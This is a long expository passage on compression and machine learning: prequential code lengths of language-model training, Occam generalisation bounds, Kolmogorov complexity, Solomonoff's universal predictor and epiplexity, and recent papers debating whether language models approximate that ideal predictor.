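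Bad early predictions make a prequential code longer. The best network on CIFAR-10 predicted new labels better than chance after about 1,000 images, but its first predictions were so bad that its total code length stayed above that of pure guessing until it had seen 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced this extra length by letting the code switch between models, so that a cautious one could predict the first labels.

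Random labels show why the loss at the end of training is a poor measure of compression. A large network can memorise random labels for all its training images, which brings its training loss close to zero. But hardly any random sequence has a short description, because there are too few short programs. The chance that any given code saves more than 11 bits on a set of random labels is at most about 1 in 1,000. In a two-part code, the memorised information adds to the number of bits needed to describe the weights. In a prequential code, the loss on each new label stays high, because memorising the first 1,000 random labels doesn't help predict the next one.

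### The code length of a pretraining run

Training a language model produces a prequential code length with almost no extra computation. The training program measures the loss on each batch of text before it uses that batch to update the weights, so if each text appears only once, the losses add up to the length of a prequential code for the whole training set. Jack Rae made this argument about large language models in a 2023 talk. The number of weights doesn't appear in the sum, so a larger model gives a shorter code if its loss falls faster or further.

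Suppose that after t tokens of training, the loss on the next token is

1.69 + 410.7 t^(−0.28) nats.

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. After a trillion tokens, the loss is 1.87 nats. The average over the whole run is higher, because the early tokens cost more. Integrating the formula from 0 to T and dividing by T gives

1.69 + (410.7 / 0.72) T^(−0.28),

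which is 1.94 nats, or 2.80 bits, for a trillion tokens. The total is about 2.8 trillion bits, or 350 GB. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the original text takes up 4 TB, so the code compresses it to less than 9% of its size.

The constants come from a 2022 fit to the losses of DeepMind's models, and other researchers have since re-estimated them, so the result is rough. The formula also leaves out the extra loss from a model's limited size. For the first million tokens or so, it gives higher losses than random guessing would, but those tokens add only a few megabytes to the total.

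A two-part code would need 337 GB to encode the same text with the finished model, at 1.87 nats per token, plus 140 GB for the model's 70 billion weights, for a total of 477 GB. So at this scale, even a two-part code compresses the training data. The prequential code is shorter by more than 120 GB, and it would still work for a model whose weights took up more space than they saved in encoding the training text. Chinchilla's 14,008% is still valid, but it measures the data needed to send the finished model to someone who wants 1 GB of Wikipedia, while the prequential code describes the whole training set to someone who starts with only the program.

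Decompressing such a file would be impractical because the receiver would have to repeat the entire training run and get exactly the same weights at every step. Some compressors do train a network on the file as they go, but NNCP, one of the best, takes 2.8 days to decode 1 GB. For large language models, the prequential code is mainly a way to measure compression.

The prequential code also gives an estimate of how much the model has learned. In the example with As and Bs, it was longer than the code one would get with the final model, and the difference was due to learning. For the trillion tokens, the difference is 350 GB minus 337 GB, or about 13 GB. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level, which *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses to estimate the description length of the final model. If the estimate is right,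 the 140 GB of weights contain only about 13 GB of information about the text.

The subtraction is hard to justify rigorously, because every bit of a prequential code encodes data and none describes the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which tries to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can take from its data, uses the same area but calls it a crude estimate. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the claim for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. They show that the difference, which they call the regret, is on average at least as large as a particular description length of the trained weights. A language model with a loss of 1.87 nats does not fit its data nearly that well, so the 13 GB remains a heuristic.

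### From short descriptions to unseen text

A model with a short description can't have memorised much, so if it fits a lot of data, it has probably found something that also holds for new data. The Occam bound turns this into a guarantee. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. For any model chosen in advance, the chance that its average loss on N independent examples is too low by ε or more is at most e^(−2Nε²). There are at most 2ᴸ models with a code of L bits, so the chance that any of them looks that much better than it is can't exceed 2ᴸ e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

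loss on new data ≤ training loss + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

With a million examples and δ = 1%, a model with a 10,000-bit description has a loss on new data at most 0.06 above its training loss. For a million-bit description, the bound on this gap rises to 0.59. At about 2.9 million bits it reaches 1 and is vacuous, because it allows the worst possible loss. A network with a million weights at 16 bits each has 16 million bits, well beyond this limit.

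The bound holds simultaneously for all models with an L-bit code, so it doesn't matter how training found the model. But the codes have to be assigned to models before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise one could always assign a one-bit code to whichever model fit the data best.

This simple version needs some adjustments for language models. It assumes independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. Log loss also has no upper limit, although mixing in a little random guessing gives it one. If 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 possible tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits. The hardest part is finding a short enough description of the model.

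*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces how researchers have shortened these descriptions. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used the size of a compressed network to bound its errors on new data. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to losses such as log loss. They described a language model by a few adjustable numbers, much as in the MNIST example, and combined this with LoRA, which changes a model's weights by adding products of small matrices. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the model with a simpler stand-in that uses at most P of m possible features. The description then only has to specify which features the stand-in uses, and the bound adds terms for how far the stand-in differs from the real model. With P = 1,000 and m = 100,000, specifying the features takes about 8,000 bits.

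Finzi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for larger models by rounding the weights to 4 bits each. But the number of bits still grows with the number of weights, which counts against a larger model even if it predicts better. *Requential Coding* (2026) gets a shorter code by training a student model on generated text and encoding the training process. For models trained on a single pass through 2 billion tokens, its bounds improve as the models get larger, and so does the measured loss on new text. An idealised version of the rounding method was competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. Earlier work had projected the same trend from the area under the loss curve, but had no rigorous code to support it.

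A larger model can have a shorter description than a smaller one, so these results answer the old objection that a model with billions of weights must be too complex to generalise. But the guarantee covers only the average loss on new text from the same source as the training data. The model could still do badly on the rare tokens that an ability may depend on, as in the multiplication example.

Yang and colleagues tested the link between code length and generalisation directly, although on image classifiers. The regret correlated with the generalisation error at more than 0.9 on two standard image collections. This is encouraging because the regret can be calculated from the training run alone, without a separate test set.

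### Is a language model a blurry JPEG?

In a 2023 essay in the *New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is a lossy photo format, which saves space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. On this view, a chatbot keeps the gist of what it has read and fills the gaps with plausible inventions. That seems to contradict the claim that language models are excellent lossless compressors.

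Both descriptions are correct, but they refer to different things. The lossless compressor consists of the model and an encoded file, which contains whatever the model failed to predict. If the model predicts "key" and the next word is "thumb", the file records "thumb". A chatbot has only the model's weights, without that file. A post on Kyunghyun Cho's website, *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, counts any mismatch between the distribution of the training text and the distribution the model has learned as a loss, and argues that training, like JPEG, inevitably causes some loss.

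Chinchilla's weights can't contain all the text it was trained on. That text was 1.4 trillion tokens long and would take more than 400 GB even when compressed using the model's own predictions. Its 70 billion weights take up 140 GB, so they could hold at most about a third of the text if they held nothing else. The real limit seems to be much lower. In 2025, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and estimated that they could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, Chinchilla's weights would hold about 32 GB.

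The comparison fails for new text. A JPEG file restores one picture and doesn't help to store others, whereas a language model shortens the description of texts it has never seen. In a prequential code, all the savings are on unseen text, because the model encodes each passage before training on it. A model that only kept blurred copies of earlier passages would therefore save little on a new one, unless the new passage repeated them. Some new passages do, since the web is full of copied text, so a low code length doesn't by itself show how much of the saving comes from repetition and how much from regularities that the model has learned.

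## Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The code lengths so far depended on a particular model, and a better model might shorten the same text further. The shortest description of all would come from a search through every possible program. Its length is the Kolmogorov complexity of the text, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who published the idea in 1965. For a string x and a universal computer U, which can run any program given enough time and memory, it is

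K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop. No program may be the beginning of another, the same condition that earlier sections placed on codewords.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two 1,000-digit numbers. The first is all 9s, and the line `for(i=0;i<1000;i++) printf("9");` prints it. The line has 32 characters, or 256 bits, so on a computer that runs this language directly, the number's complexity is at most 256 bits. Printing a million 9s would take only three more characters. The second number is random, and a program that prints it generally has to contain the digits themselves, which take about 3,322 bits. As with the random labels in the previous section, a much shorter description is possible but very unlikely.

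Shannon's entropy measures a source, whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures a single string. A source that tosses a fair coin 1,000 times has an entropy of 1,000 bits. All its outcomes are equally likely, so a code based on their probabilities uses 1,000 bits for each, including 1,000 heads in a row. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that such a code doesn't distinguish regular outcomes from irregular ones. The length of the shortest program does, because a short loop can print 1,000 heads. Regular outcomes are so rare, however, that the two measures nearly agree on average. The average Kolmogorov complexity of a source's messages is at least the entropy, and exceeds it by at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the source.

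### A mixture of all programs

Solomonoff's predictor turns program lengths into probabilities. Suppose we feed a universal computer the results of coin tosses instead of a written program. The tosses produce any particular program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ. Let M(x) be the probability that the computer prints a string beginning with x, which is the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs that print such a string. The predicted probability that A comes next after x is then M(xA) / M(x).

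One can also define the predictor as a mixture of all computable predictors, in which each predictor μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest program. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two definitions agree to within a constant factor, although the first uses only programs with fixed outputs and the second also includes predictors that give probabilities.

A mixture of four predictors, with invented program lengths, is small enough to calculate by hand. The last two columns show each predictor's weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the letters so far.

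| Predictor | Program length | Weight | After AAA | After AAAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Always A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| AAAB, repeated | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| AB, repeated | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 7/16 | 5/32 |

After AAA, two patterns still fit perfectly. "Always A" has a shorter program than "AAAB, repeated", so it has twice the weight. With the coin included, the mixture gives a probability of 9/14, or 64%, that the next letter is A. If the next letter is B instead, "always A" is ruled out, and the probability of an A after AAAB is 90%. The mixture gives more weight to the simpler explanation but can recover when it fails, because the other explanations are still in the mixture.

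The total for AAABAAAB is 65/512, so the mixture's surprise at these eight letters is 2.98 bits. It would stay below 3 bits if the pattern went on forever, because the predictor "AAAB, repeated" always contributes 1/8 to the total. The same argument works for the full mixture. Its probability for x is a sum in which no term is negative, so it is at least as large as any single term:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

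Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

Under the dominance bound, the mixture's code for any string is longer than a computable predictor's code by at most the length of that predictor's program. If the program has 1,000 bits and the string has a million symbols, the excess is at most 0.001 bits per symbol. LessWrong's *solomonoff induction* applies this bound to the reader. If a program could simulate you, the mixture includes that program, so it does at most a bounded amount worse than you at predicting anything.

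The bound also covers predictors that learn. A program that trains a neural network on a text while encoding it is a computable predictor, and it is short. The training run in the previous section compressed a trillion tokens to about 350 GB, so Solomonoff's mixture would need at most about 350 GB plus the length of the training program to encode the same tokens, and perhaps much less.

### How much error there can be

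The dominance bound holds for every string, whatever produced it. To measure how close the predictions come to the true probabilities, we have to assume a source. Suppose a computable source μ produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. Averaged over the sequences μ might produce, the mixture's total excess surprise is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 nats.

Every error in a probability costs a minimum amount of surprise. If the true probability of a 0 is p and the mixture gives it q, the expected excess is at least 2(p − q)² nats, a fact known as Pinsker's inequality. For example, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the excess is 0.0204 nats and the minimum is 0.02. Adding up the minimum costs over the whole sequence can't give more than K(μ) ln 2, so

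total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

Solomonoff published this result in 1978, and Vitányi and Li call it celebrated. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound twice as large because they add up the errors for both symbols.

If 1,000 bits are enough to describe the source, the expected total squared error is at most 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347, however long the sequence. An error of 0.1 in a probability adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700. In a sequence of a billion symbols, that is fewer than 1 in 28,000. The bound is useless for the first 347 symbols, because a squared error can't exceed 1.

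The mixture can have low error even when it can't guess every symbol. Vitányi and Li describe a sequence in which digits of π alternate with random digits. The mixture's probability for the correct digit of π approaches 1, while its probability for each random digit approaches 1/10, which is the best any predictor can do. This example has ten symbols instead of two, but *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the convergence results to any finite alphabet.

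If the source involves no chance, we can also limit the number of wrong guesses the mixture makes when it always guesses the symbol it considers most probable. Whenever that guess is wrong, the mixture gave the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of surprise. With a source of 1,000 bits, the mixture can therefore never make more than 1,000 wrong guesses. If the source does involve chance, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities keeps making mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that the number of additional mistakes the mixture makes grows at most with the square root of the number this informed predictor makes. If the informed predictor makes a hundred times as many mistakes, the bound on the additional ones grows roughly tenfold.

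These results limit the total error but not when it occurs. Errors can come late if a source behaves simply for a long time and then changes, and the description of the change adds to K(μ). Most of the error may also come at the start. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that keeps repeating one picture with a complexity of a million bits. The bound on the total error is huge, but after the picture has appeared once, a short instruction to copy it describes everything that follows, so the bound on future errors is small.

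The bound also holds only on average over sequences. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) discusses sequences that pass every computable test for having come from the source, but on which the mixture's squared errors may have an infinite total. Such exceptions have probability zero. As a remedy, the paper proposes predicting with the single computable source that best explains the data so far.

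### The choice of universal computer

Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the mixture's weights do too. For any string, however complicated, someone could build a universal computer that prints it when given a one-bit program, so the string would count as simple on that computer.

The standard reply is that the choice of computer changes complexities by no more than a constant. If a 500-bit program makes computer B imitate computer A, then anything with a complexity of 1,000 bits on A has a complexity of at most 1,500 bits on B. The bound on the total squared error rises from 347 to 520, which hardly matters over a billion symbols. But the constant can be very large. If the imitation program needed a billion bits, the bound would rise to about 347 million, and the theorem would be useless for sequences with fewer symbols than that.

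Rathmanner and Hutter therefore restrict the claim to "natural" computers, those with a short imitation program on some agreed reference computer. They admit that there is no agreed reference and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. They also suggest starting the sequence with everything already known, perhaps all of science, which would provide so much data that the choice of computer would matter little. This helps if the constant is small compared with the data. The objection still holds for short sequences with no background knowledge, because one can choose a computer that predicts any given continuation. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff lists subjectivity among the properties of his method.

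### An ideal that no computer can calculate

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But this program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

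Running all programs side by side and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far doesn't get around this, because a shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to know whether it will finish. The same problem affects M(x). Its estimate rises towards the true value as more programs finish, but nobody can tell how much is still missing.

Solomonoff maintained in 2009 that the method's incomputability in no way prevents practical prediction, and he had earlier called the method a kind of gold standard. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which no machine can calculate in practice but which chess programs approximate well. The comparison is imperfect because perfect chess needs only a finite calculation. They also concede that existing approximations of the mixture are either infeasible or fairly crude.

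A smaller mixture can keep the same kind of guarantee. The dominance bound holds for any list of predictors whose weights add up to at most 1, and a predictor with weight w can beat the mixture by at most log₂(1/w) bits. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, mixes predictors that look back at the last few symbols, each with its own rules for how far to look. For binary data and at most five symbols of context, there are 458,330 sets of such rules, and each further symbol roughly squares that number. The method can still compute the exact mixture efficiently because the sets share most of their parts. Its guarantee covers only predictors of this kind, so it won't learn to predict the digits of π.

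Solomonoff's theorem guarantees nothing about a learner that isn't a mixture, such as a neural network, and only experiments can show how close such a learner comes to the ideal predictor.

### When the source isn't computable

The convergence theorem assumes that a program can compute the source's probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a weak assumption, because every physical system that we know of follows laws that a computer can calculate, using random numbers if necessary. A coin might still have a bias that no program can compute exactly, but this matters little because a computable number can approximate the bias to any desired accuracy.

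Solomonoff's mixture does well whenever some computable predictor does well, whether or not the source is computable. For example, the learning rule used earlier for As and Bs is computable, and it works for a coin with any bias. Over a million tosses, it needs only about 10 bits more than a predictor that knows the bias. By the dominance bound, the mixture needs at most a short program's length more than the learning rule.

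The size of K(μ) seems to me a more serious limit than its existence, because it could be very large for human writing. If describing the source of all text took a trillion bits, the bound on the total squared error would be 347 billion, which would guarantee nothing for a text of fewer than 347 billion symbols.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that it does, because the calculation produces a preference for simplicity without assuming one. Suppose all programs of exactly 1,000 bits are equally likely. A program that needs only 100 bits appears 2⁹⁰⁰ times among them, because the remaining 900 bits can be anything. One that needs 110 bits appears 2⁸⁹⁰ times, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times the weight.

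The result depends on which things one treats as equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this problem with 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls. One could treat every possible number of black balls as equally likely, or every possible sequence of colours. After 999 black balls in a row, the first assumption gives the next ball a probability of 1,000/1,001 of being black. The second still gives it 1/2, so someone who assumed this would never learn from experience. Treating programs as equally likely, instead of the sequences they print, is a similar choice. It is reasonable, but it introduces the preference for simplicity.

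Convergence doesn't require a preference for short programs. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states the bound for a general mixture, in which the total divergence is at most the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the weight of the true source. If a mixture gave a very complicated source a weight of 1/2 and that source was the true one, the total divergence would be at most one bit. But no mixture can give a large weight to each of infinitely many sources, so the weights have to shrink eventually. Giving shorter programs more weight helps if the world's regularities tend to have short programs.

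Rathmanner and Hutter offer some evidence that real sources have short programs. For instance, image compressors that look for simple repeating structure work particularly well on natural scenery. But expecting the future to be simple because the past was simple relies on reasoning from past experience, which the theory was supposed to justify. David Hume raised the same problem in the eighteenth century. The theorem therefore supports a conditional version of Occam's razor, that a predictor which favours short programs will learn quickly if the source has one.

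Solomonoff's theory doesn't support the stricter rule of keeping only the best explanation. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin that comes up heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, where the evidence makes the first twice as likely as the second. The more likely hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the better prediction is 4/9, the average of the two weighted by how likely each is. Vitányi and Li also prove that with enough data the shortest program usually predicts well by itself, but that it can fail on sequences that are not typical of their source.

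### Limited time

Solomonoff's mixture gives a program the same weight whether it takes a second or a billion years. Leonid Levin's version of complexity adds a charge for running time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }.

Doubling the running time adds one bit to the total. If a program of 3,000 bits prints the first million digits of π in 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, its total is 3,040 bits, compared with 3.32 million for writing out the digits. Unlike K, this quantity is computable. One can stop any program as soon as its total exceeds the best found so far, so the search is finite. But it may be far too long to finish in practice, since for a total of 3,040 bits it could take about 2³⁰⁴⁰ steps.

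This is because Levin's formula counts the time needed to run a program but not the time needed to find it. Suppose one of the pseudorandom generators described earlier stretches a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits. A short, fast program can print the output, so the output's complexity is low even when running time is counted. Solomonoff's mixture would have a total surprise of little more than 1,000 bits, but an efficient predictor would have a surprise of about one bit on each of the million symbols. No general bound like Solomonoff's can therefore hold for predictors with limited time.

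Just recognising that a string has a short, fast program is also hard. An efficient test for this would accept the generator's output and reject nearly all sequences of real coin tosses, since few of them have short descriptions. It would therefore distinguish the generator's output from random sequences, so no such test can exist if one-way functions exist.

Meta-complexity is the study of how hard it is to answer such questions about complexity. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys recent results that connect it to learning. A central problem in the field is to decide, for a given string, whether some program of at most s bits prints it within t steps. Many of the results show that a procedure for telling structured strings from random ones is enough to construct a learning algorithm, even if it answers only yes or no and doesn't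 reveal the program that prints the string. In some settings, efficient learning is possible exactly when a particular problem in meta-complexity is easy.

The survey also covers attempts to apply Solomonoff's method using estimates of time-bounded complexity. Some familiar rules of the theory can fail when time is limited. For example, the total information in two strings is nearly the same whichever is described first, but this does not always hold under a time limit. The earlier example of a source that sends its seed last shows how much the order can affect prediction.

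These barriers apply to learners that must handle every source an efficient program can sample from, including sources built to hide their structure. Goldberg and colleagues note that narrower learning tasks are more likely to have efficient solutions. Nobody has shown that ordinary text is as hard to predict as the output of a cipher, and the success of language models suggests that much of it is easier.

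### Epiplexity

For a predictor with limited time, pseudorandom data are as unpredictable as coin tosses. Neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity reflects this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a pair of measures that do, based on the two-part code from the previous section. Among all programs that can calculate probabilities and generate samples within a time limit T, take the program P that minimises

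length of P + expected surprise of the data under P.

The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data, and the expected surprise is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that a learner with limited time can extract, and time-bounded entropy is meant to measure what still looks random to that learner.

The table compares the measures for three sources of a million bits. As before, the figures for the generator are only illustrative.

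| Source | Shannon entropy | Typical Kolmogorov complexity | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | small |
| 01, repeated | 0 | small | small | small |
| Generator with a 1,000-bit seed | 1,000 | little more than 1,000 | nearly 1,000,000 | small |

All three have low epiplexity, since there is little in any of them for a fast learner to find. High epiplexity requires structure that is complicated but learnable. Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine how cells on a grid live and die, is a possible example. With unlimited time, a predictor could run the rules forward from the starting position, and its program would be short. A predictor without time for that might do better by learning which shapes tend to form and how they move and collide, which takes a longer program. The program that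 produced the data is always good enough for Solomonoff's mixture, but a learner with limited time may have to learn more than that program contains.

The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman level at board games by playing against itself. The rules and the training procedure have a short description, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains almost no information. By the new measure it can contain a great deal, because computation has turned the rules into a form a fast player can use.

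An older measure called sophistication is also meant to separate structure from randomness, but it doesn't limit how long a program can run. It therefore allows short programs that take enormously long to run, and many objects that look complicated turn out to have one. Nor can anyone prove that a particular string has high sophistication, because any fixed system of axioms has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which no proof can establish a string's Kolmogorov complexity or sophistication.

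So far, the theory of epiplexity doesn't guarantee much structure either. Assuming that one-way functions exist, the paper proves that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. That logarithm rises only from about 20 to about 30 when the data grow from a million bits to a billion. The proof doesn't identify any of these sources.

The claim that real data contain much more rests on estimates from trained neural networks, since nobody can search all programs within a time limit. One method measures the area under the loss curve. Another, more rigorous according to the paper, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up how far their predictions differ during training. For each computation budget, the researchers look for the model size and amount of training data that give the shortest total description.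 The area under the curve usually gives the larger figure, but both methods tend to rank datasets similarly. In typical datasets, the estimated epiplexity is orders of magnitude smaller than the time-bounded entropy.

The researchers also report that epiplexity correlates with how well a model does on data unlike its training data. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, which may be irrelevant to a given task.

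## Whether language models approximate the ideal predictor

The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor can mean three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that a neural network could represent an approximation, that training on log loss produces one, or that existing models behave like one.

Whether language models approximate the ideal predictor depends on what counts as an approximation, because no program can match the ideal predictor on every sequence. For any predictor of 0s and 1s that a computer can run, we can write a second program that runs the predictor at each step and prints whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability. However long the sequence gets, the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2. The ideal predictor, Solomonoff's mixture, makes only a finite number of wrong guesses on the same sequence,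 because a program produces it. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Tom Sterkenburg concluded in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal predictor's optimality properties.

Such a sequence is unlikely to be a problem for a language model. The program that prints it would have to contain the model, and Chinchilla's weights alone take up 1.1 trillion bits, so the mixture could make about a trillion wrong guesses and still meet its guarantee. In practice, approximating the ideal has to mean predicting nearly as well on some limited class of sequences, and much of the disagreement is about which class to use.

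### Networks trained on random programs

A network can learn to predict like a mixture without being given a list of the predictors in it. Suppose we generate 16,000 training sequences from the four small predictors in the previous section, in proportion to their weights: 8,000 from the fair coin, 4,000 from "always A", and 2,000 from each of the two repeating patterns. About 7,000 of these sequences begin with AAA, and about 4,500 of those continue with another A. To minimise log loss, the network should therefore give another A a probability of 4,500/7,000, or 9/14, after AAA, the same probability the mixture gave.

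If the training sequences come from random programs instead, the same reasoning leads to Solomonoff's mixture. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output. Some programs never stop, so the researchers limited each one to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. They also changed how they sampled programs, which made interesting ones 137 times as common. They proved that such a change keeps the predictor universal, because it is equivalent to choosing a different universal computer.

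The networks included Transformers, LSTMs (an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory), and simpler recurrent networks, some with an external stack or tape to write on. Each type came in three sizes, and each training run used 64 million sequences.

Measuring how close a network comes to the ideal predictor requires a class of sequences for which the ideal predictions can be computed. Grau-Moya and colleagues used binary sequences in which each symbol depends on the last few, because context tree weighting computes the exact mixture for these, which is the ideal predictor. After training on such sequences, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched the ideal predictor. On one example, the Transformer's predictions were almost identical to the ideal ones.

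Nobody can compute the ideal predictor for the random programs, so the researchers used a loose upper limit on its loss, based on the length of the program behind each sequence after removing redundant instructions. All the networks did better than this limit, although they never saw the programs. Larger networks did better than smaller ones, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. But the ideal predictor would also beat this limit, so the result doesn't show how much the networks could still improve.

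The Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, whereas the ideal predictor improves as a sequence gets longer. The LSTMs did best at this length. The researchers also took the networks trained on random programs and tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The Transformers transferred best, but the gain in accuracy was small.

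These experiments show that ordinary networks can represent the ideal predictor for some limited classes, and that training on log loss can find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff's method is. The results also don't carry over directly to language models, because random programs hardly ever print anything like English. Training on log loss moves a network towards the mixture of sources behind its own training data, and for a language model those sources are mostly human writers.

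### A small average error can hide a large one

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds for a network that only approximates it. They define η as the total number of bits by which the network's expected loss exceeds the mixture's on sequences drawn from the mixture. The network's total squared prediction error, averaged over all sources by weight, exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most 0.69η. For a single source with weight w, the excess can be on the order of η/w, which is very large for a rare source.

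Suppose a source always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives the opening symbols a probability of one in a million. We change the ideal predictor only so that it treats the million symbols after this opening as coin tosses. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, but only one sequence in a million drawn from the mixture has this opening, so the million changes add at most one bit to the expected total. On the rare source, though, the changed predictor does no better than guessing for those million symbols.

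The same was true of the model that can't multiply, whose average loss hardly showed the missing ability. The theorem also suggests that including more data from a rare task would help. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training data, the extra error on that family is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ. Raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred makes the second term 10,000 times smaller. Li and Teng see this as a reason to collect or generate extra data for important but rare tasks.

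An imperfect predictor is also far more sensitive than the ideal one to the choice of universal computer. If each of two computers can imitate the other with a 500-bit program, switching between them multiplies η in Li and Teng's bound by up to 4⁵⁰⁰, which leaves no useful guarantee.

Every runnable predictor has a sequence that always contradicts it, so none can stay within a finite η of Solomonoff's mixture forever. For real networks, the results therefore apply only to sequences of limited length or to smaller mixtures. The paper is a very recent preprint, and its authors state that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked them.

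### Whether log loss favours short programs

Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei argued in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) that ordinary language-model training approximates Solomonoff's mixture regardless of the training data. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim criticised this argument in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026).

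The argument starts from arithmetic coding, which can use a trained model to compress a text x. A decoder that contains the model, together with the compressed file, is a program that prints x. It is therefore one of the programs in Solomonoff's sum M(x), and so are its variants with other random seeds. Adding up the weights of only these programs gives a sum, M̄(x), that can't exceed M(x). Minimising log loss amounts to minimising the length of such a program, because if training lowers the surprise of x by 10 bits, the program becomes 10 bits shorter and its weight rises by a factor of 1,024.

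Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but point out that a rising lower bound needn't approach M(x), because other programs may supply most of the sum. The problem is worse for predictions, which depend on the ratio of two such sums. Suppose the model's programs contribute 1/100 to M(x) and 1/200 to M(xA), so that the model gives A a probability of 1/2. If the full sums are 1/10 and 1/11, the ideal predictor gives A a probability of 91%. If they are 1/10 and 1/150, it gives A a probability of 7%. The same construction would also work with gzip, which nobody considers an approximation to the ideal predictor.

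In a later version, Wan and Mei state the missing step as an assumption that M̄ is approximately equal to M for the text so far. If so, the model's next-token probabilities are close to Solomonoff's, but the assumption already includes most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

Zenil and colleagues also object more generally that a low log loss doesn't prove that a language model contains something like Solomonoff's method, though they don't claim that it can't. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training data, and nothing in the formula gives more weight to shorter programs. If someone filters the data or repeats part of it, the best predictor changes. The networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues learned to favor short programs from data that random programs had produced.

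### A preference for simple functions

A preference for simplicity could also come from the network itself. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied small networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, which allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. When the weights were chosen at random, some simple functions came up again and again, whereas if all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. The highest probability a function could reach fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased, much as Solomonoff's weights do.

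This bias exists before training. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues found that, for similarly small problems, the untrained network's bias combined with the data accurately predicted which functions training would produce. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider such a bias very convenient for approximating Solomonoff's method when data are limited.

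The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the resemblance suggests, because these studies estimated complexity with a relative of the method behind gzip. It detects repetition but would treat the digits of π as random, even though a short program can generate them. Zenil and colleagues object to this kind of evidence in general, because a preference for repetitive patterns does not establish a preference for short programs. Functions of seven bits are also much simpler than a model of English, so the findings may not carry over.

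### Learning from the context

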